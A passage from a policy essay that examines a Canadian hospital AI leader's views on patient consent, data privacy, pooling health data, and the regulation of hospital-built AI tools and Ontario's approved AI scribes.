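There are good reasons to treat the two tools differently. CHARTwatch's risk level changes from hour to hour and carries little stigma, while a label for drug use can affect someone for years. The drug-use algorithm could also reveal something a patient had chosen not to tell the hospital. CHARTwatch uses measurements that staff take to watch for deterioration, as most patients on a ward would expect. If people who inject drugs came to fear the label, some might avoid the hospital altogether and could die as a result.

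A less flattering explanation is that the team asked patients about one tool and not the other. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe extensive work with the doctors and nurses who would use CHARTwatch. They list doctors, nurses, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist on the committee that refined the response to its alerts, but no patients. Patients might well have approved of the alerts, but they might have had more questions about the palliative care team's daily list, which could lead to a conversation about end-of-life care without the patient knowing that a computer's score had prompted it.

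### Telling patients, and asking them

Mamdani does not appear to have said publicly whether hospitals should tell patients when AI is involved in their care, or ask their permission. He had opportunities to do so. On MindSea's *Moving Digital Health* podcast, he explained how CHARTwatch sorts patients and pages staff, and how his designers ask users, meaning hospital staff, about details as small as the font. With 20Sense, he discussed guardrails in general, saying that too many can stifle innovation while blind trust can lead to serious mistakes.

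His closest remarks on consent concern consumer technology. He told Digital Health Canada that people constantly give data away by clicking "I agree" without reading the terms, and that he had done so himself for a pair of Meta glasses with a built-in camera. His point was that people share data more freely than they realize. But the example also shows that a click may not be informed consent, and it is harder for a patient to walk away from a hospital than for a shopper to decide against buying glasses.

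British Columbia's June 2026 framework makes informed consent "a fundamental requirement" when an AI system creates or uses personal information that could identify someone, and when a person interacts with an AI agent. People must know about and agree to both the use of their data and the implications of the system. Staff must explain how they will collect, process, store and share the data, in a way that suits people with different languages and levels of understanding. The province expects its health ministry and health authorities to begin complying by August 31, 2027. The framework does not apply in Ontario, where Mamdani works.

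Read literally, the B.C. rule would cover CHARTwatch, which has to identify a patient to page the right doctor. It would also cover the drug-use algorithm, which patients have far more reason to object to. The framework leaves the choice between opting in and opting out to existing law. That choice matters a great deal for a warning system because many patients arrive too ill to consider a form. If those who distrust hospitals opted out most often, they would lose whatever protection the alerts provide, and the hospital would know even less about how well the tool works for them. If the hospital instead added a line to its general admission form, it would get the kind of agreement Mamdani gave to Meta.

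A better rule for tools like CHARTwatch would be to tell every patient, in plain words, that software helps staff watch for deterioration, and to answer their questions. Hospitals could then ask for explicit consent only for tools that infer something sensitive or that patients deal with directly. Mamdani suggested a tool of the second kind to Bresge, a chatbot that could stay in touch with patients after they leave hospital, answer their questions and tell them when to call their doctor. A patient who mistook the chatbot for a nurse might trust its advice too much, so the hospital should make clear from the first message that it is a machine.

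## What does he want from privacy rules and Canadian regulation?

Mamdani wants hospitals to protect patients' privacy while using far more of their data. He has thought since his first years running the Unity Health programme that hospitals are too quick to refuse uses that the law allows.

### The early dispute over patient data

Mamdani told Digital Health Canada that when the hospital's privacy officers and lawyers refused access to the data, his team asked them which legislation forbade the work, and the officers and lawyers could not name any. The team then consulted an outside law firm, which said the project was lawful and explained the conditions. The team took that opinion back to the hospital's own lawyers, who were generalists with little expertise in privacy.

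The hospital changed its mind partly because of the legal opinion and partly because of Li Ka-shing, a very big donor whom Mamdani says nobody in the leadership was willing to refuse. Mamdani concludes that people's unwillingness is usually a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. But a donor's importance is a poor guide to whether a use of data is good for patients, and a hospital with the same legal rights but no such donor might have kept saying no.

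Ontario's health privacy law, the Personal Health Information Protection Act of 2004, makes the law firm's answer plausible. A hospital may use patients' records to treat them, to plan and evaluate its services, and to improve the quality of care, without asking each patient again. It must use no more information than it reasonably needs and must keep the records secure. Research has stricter requirements, including a written plan and approval from a research ethics board. A hospital also needs a separate legal basis to give identifiable records to another organization.

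A warning system that a hospital builds for its own wards fits the purpose of improving care fairly well. It fits less well when the work is also meant to produce a commercial product, as some of Unity Health's work now is. Mamdani's story is about whether a hospital may use its own data on its own patients, and it doesn't settle what a start-up may do with that data.

The staff who refused also had reasons to be careful, even if they were wrong about the law. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports at least 14 major cyberattacks on Canadian hospitals, laboratories and health networks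 between 2015 and 2023.

### Pooling data across hospitals

Mamdani told Bresge that hospitals need strong privacy and security protections and "a progressive data governance framework" that gives data to the people who need it. He did not define "progressive", and the effect of such a framework depends heavily on who counts as needing the data. A doctor on the ward, a hospital data scientist and a company developing a product could all claim to need it.

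He has two main arguments for connecting hospitals' data. One is that a patient treated at one hospital may go to another a month later, where the AI will have no data from the earlier visit. The other is that a single hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease to build an algorithm. In a July 2023 interview with Unity Health Toronto, he said his hospital might see only a couple of cases in a year, but a hundred hospitals together would see enough.

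These uses carry different risks. Following a patient between hospitals requires live records with a name attached. Hospitals can remove names before training a model on a rare disease, but an unusual diagnosis, an age and a small town could still be enough to identify someone.

Pooling would also make it easier to check how well a tool works for small groups of patients, although it can't supply the missing race data or replace each hospital's own tests.

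He wants the provinces to agree on data standards so that Canada can build national data sets. Speaking to 20Sense, he praised Alberta for deciding to combine its data across the province. Chuck (2025) similarly argues in *Beyond Silos and Perpetual Pilots* that Canada cannot spread health innovations widely without data systems that cover the country. A panel Mamdani joined in March 2026 proposed provincial "sandboxes", shared environments where hospitals, researchers and companies could work with pooled data, though Temerty Medicine attributes the proposal to the panel as a whole.

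Federal policy has since moved in this direction. T-CAIREM's *In the Media* notes that Amol Verma, who led the clinical work on CHARTwatch, and Fahad Razak will receive $100 million under the federal AI strategy of June 2026 to extend VITAL, an Ontario health data project, to the rest of Canada. On a podcast from the bank RBC, Razak argued that zero risk is not possible, so the goal should be disciplined and transparent systems. That is reasonable, but a larger pool of data means one breach can expose more people. The public will need to know who can see the data, how anyone would detect misuse and what the penalty would be. Mamdani has said little about any of these questions.

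### Is a hospital like a smartphone?

Mamdani argues that people already give their data away. He told Digital Health Canada that phones track their owners and that his watch senses his temperature and estimates his heart rate. He said Meta can use the data from his Meta glasses for whatever it wants, and "I'm okay with that for some reason."

The comparison is weak because hospital records can reveal an addiction, a psychiatric illness or a terminal diagnosis, and few people choose to be ill. Patients who refuse can also be denied care. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a health policy meeting, mentions a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked for no AI scribe.

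Even the glasses record bystanders, who haven't agreed to it, and Mamdani's comfort with his own choice is no evidence that they would be comfortable too. A patient whose old records are used to train a model is in a similar position.

He could make a better argument without mentioning phones. A warning system uses patients' readings for the care they came for, and the hospital, unlike Meta, is not free to use them for whatever it likes. This argument supports CHARTwatch at St. Michael's much more than it supports using the same records to develop a product for sale.

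### Guardrails and the "eight ball"

Mamdani's position on regulation has been fairly general. In 2023 he told Unity Health Toronto that too many guardrails can stifle innovation, but that AI shouldn't be trusted blindly because it makes mistakes. He told 20Sense much the same six months later. Hardly anyone would disagree, and the hard part is deciding which guardrails are excessive. In the 2023 interview he called a lack of data and AI literacy the biggest threat, which suggests he was then more worried about people misunderstanding AI than about gaps in the law.

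In both interviews he recommended the Good Machine Learning Practice principles, which Health Canada, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the UK's medicines regulator published in 2021. The ten principles are written mainly for medical device makers. They call for clinical and technical experts to work together throughout a product's life, for data that represent the intended patients, and for separate training and testing data. They also include testing how well people perform with the model, giving users clear information and monitoring the model after launch.

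Much of this resembles what Mamdani's team did at Unity Health, which is probably why he likes the principles. But they are guidance, so a careless developer can ignore them without breaking the law.

By July 2025 he sounded more impatient. He told Digital Health Canada that Canada was "behind the eight ball in terms of regulation" and quite far behind the European Union. That criticism is compatible with his advice to hospitals to choose a framework and proceed, since clear rules can speed up adoption by establishing what hospitals and companies have to prove. However, he did not say which European rules he wanted Canada to copy, and some would have made his own work harder.

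That matters because he wants new products to begin in hospitals. His commentary *Canada's health innovation imperative* appeared in CMAJ that same week, and T-CAIREM lists a reprint with a headline about the need for Canada to back solutions developed within health care. Explaining his reasoning to MindSea earlier, he said many health start-ups fail because they choose the wrong clinical problem, have no contact with working clinicians or train their models on research data that do not resemble real hospital data. A hospital can provide the right problem, the clinicians and the real data, and he described his own as a "living lab" where companies could join a project from the first day.

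His frustration with Canada's progress has some support. *Are Canada's Health Systems Capable of Innovation?* (Allin and Laporte, 2025) reports that little has changed in the ten years since a federal panel reported on health innovation. But if hospitals are to become a main source of medical AI, the rules for the tools they build will be very important, and Canada's rules are least developed in this area.

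### What Canadian rules cover

Canada has no general AI law. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025, and Chambers reports that the government will not revive it. Medical AI falls under the ordinary rules for medical devices, which cover software meant to diagnose or treat patients, or to inform their diagnosis or treatment. Whether Health Canada reviews a tool depends on who supplies it and what it is for.

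| Tool | Do the federal device rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Warning system that a hospital builds and uses only on its own patients | Generally no |
| The same system sold by a company | Yes |
| AI scribe that only writes notes | Generally no |
| Health chatbot for the public | Depends on its stated purpose |

Devices fall into four classes by risk, and those in higher classes need more evidence. The University of Ottawa's *Navigating Class I SaMD* explains that the class depends on the maker's stated use, so the same algorithm can fall into Class I or Class II. Software that gives a clinician background information may belong in Class I, but a company selling CHARTwatch would struggle to describe it that way because its pages are meant to trigger action.

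Health Canada has updated these rules without a new law. According to the department's project on *Adaptive machine learning enabled medical devices*, changing an algorithm has required a new submission, which delays patients' access to improvements. Health Canada's February 2025 guidance lets a company describe certain updates in advance and have them authorized with the original product. In the guidance, Health Canada also asks for evidence of how a device performs for different groups, according to *Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence safeguard*. *Pre-market considerations for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), from the law firm Fasken, notes that Health Canada can also attach conditions to a licence.

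This is the best case for Canada's incremental approach, because it fixed a specific problem within a system that companies already knew. Some participants at the C.D. Howe meeting wanted Canada to be a "fast follower" that learns from other countries' mistakes. Germany, for example, began paying for prescribed health apps early and found that clinicians and patients lacked training, a problem France then addressed in its own scheme. Other participants thought that following would keep Canada behind, and wanted a national testing environment and coordinated purchasing. Most agreed that the main obstacle was that 13 provinces and territories each buy and regulate health technology separately, which a federal AI law would not solve.

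Canada now compares less poorly with Europe than it did when Mamdani made the comparison. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Europe still has a law and a timetable, and Canada has neither, but those duties do not yet protect European patients.

Ontario has gone further than Ottawa in legislating on AI. A 2024 provincial law, in force since January 2025, allows the government to make public bodies disclose their use of AI, manage its risks and meet technical standards. Chambers says the law can cover hospitals. But it mostly gives the government power to write rules later, so what a hospital must do depends on regulations. The law also allows the province to ban uses of AI, but the Auditor General noted in May 2026 that it had not identified any to ban.

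### Tools that hospitals build

Health Canada's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* states that the device regulations apply to devices imported or sold in Canada. A hospital that builds a warning system for its own wards neither imports nor sells it. CHARTwatch could therefore run at St. Michael's without the federal review that a company would need to sell the same software to another hospital, even though a missed alert poses the same risk to patients in both.

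Europe is ahead here. Hospitals there can also skip the usual approval process for tools they build themselves, under certain conditions. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* explains that the hospital must have safety standards and quality management, must not produce the tool on an industrial scale, and must show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

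That last condition could be a problem for programmes like Mamdani's. Companies already sell deterioration warning systems, so a European hospital that wanted its own CHARTwatch would have to explain why none of them was suitable. The hospital also could not simply send the tool to other hospitals, as Mamdani's team once tried to do with a model that forecast emergency department crowding. The EU is considering a proposal, described in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, to loosen these rules. Hospitals could share their tools when public health or patient safety justifies it, and would have ten years to stop relying on the exemption once an equivalent product came onto the market.

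Canada could copy the quality requirements without the ban on competing with commercial products. A hospital could still build the tools its staff need, but it would have to document its testing, monitor the tools and report serious failures. Unity Health already did much of this voluntarily, so the rule would add little work there. It would require more changes at a hospital with less experience. The voluntary T-CAIREM framework could be a starting point.

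### What happened with AI scribes

Ontario had very few guardrails for AI scribes, so its experience is a good test of Mamdani's worry about having too many. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 companies whose scribes doctors and other clinicians could buy. The Auditor General examined how the agency chose them. Each company had run its software on the same two simulated consultations and submitted the notes, and medical evaluators had found errors in the notes from all 20.

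Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up information, including a statement that there were no masses when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The scoring explains how these products won approval. A company's presence in Ontario was worth 30% of the points, the accuracy of its notes 4% and its controls on bias 2%. Companies needed 371 points out of 530, and one that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security could still earn up to 437. Companies also didn't have to demonstrate the software live, so one could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

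Two recordings are too few to estimate how often an AI scribe makes mistakes in practice, and the products have probably changed since 2025. The test also assessed notes before clinicians had corrected them. Still, the evaluation failed in its main purpose, because the products were approved even though most of the notes contained wrong drugs.

Mamdani had assumed that a clinician would catch such errors. In 2023 he told Unity Health Toronto that AI could draft notes so that the clinician "only has to review, edit and approve" them. Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors were supposed to do this, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommends requiring that confirmation. This would help, but a busy doctor could confirm a note without reading it, so the province also needs to reject inaccurate products before doctors use them.

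Ontario Health, where Mamdani is now clinical lead for AI, advised on the purchase and supplied some of the evaluators. The approved list took effect in April 2025, when he was still at Unity Health.

That same month, England's health service took a stricter approach, telling its organizations to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as low-risk medical devices. In Canada, a national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded digital health organization, included live demonstrations in its vendor testing. This evidently did not deter clinicians, since more than 10,000 registered within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, and several regions had to close registration. About 90% of them later called the scribe valuable, though this does not show that its notes were accurate.

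### The rules he has asked for

Mamdani's clearest request for oversight concerns chatbots that the public uses for health advice. In Hospital News' *How AI could help or hinder Canada's health care system* (March 2026), he said he wanted to make sure such tools "have been vetted" before their release. He said studies had put the accuracy of ChatGPT's health information anywhere from 20% to 95%, and that the 20% worried him. That range mixes different questions and probably different versions of the software, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of any current chatbot, but it does support testing each product on the kinds of questions people will ask it.

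He did not say who should do the vetting. In the same article, Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared medical AI to drugs, which an independent authority must review for safety. The current device rules may not ensure such a review for chatbots, because the rules depend on the maker's stated purpose. Companies often state that their chatbot is not for diagnosis, but people describe their symptoms to it anyway. An effective rule would have to consider how people use the product.

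His other requests are mostly about data. He asks for common standards across the provinces, hospital records that connect with one another, and access for those who need them. He does not appear to have publicly asked for a Canadian version of the EU's AI Act, changes to Ontario's privacy law, mandatory accuracy tests for scribes, or outside review of the tools that hospitals build for themselves. He has told Unity Health Toronto that he takes part in discussions to inform regulation, so he may have been more specific in private. A public proposal on hospital-built tools would be especially useful from him, because few people in Canada know better what such a rule would cost a hospital and which requirements would catch a dangerous tool.
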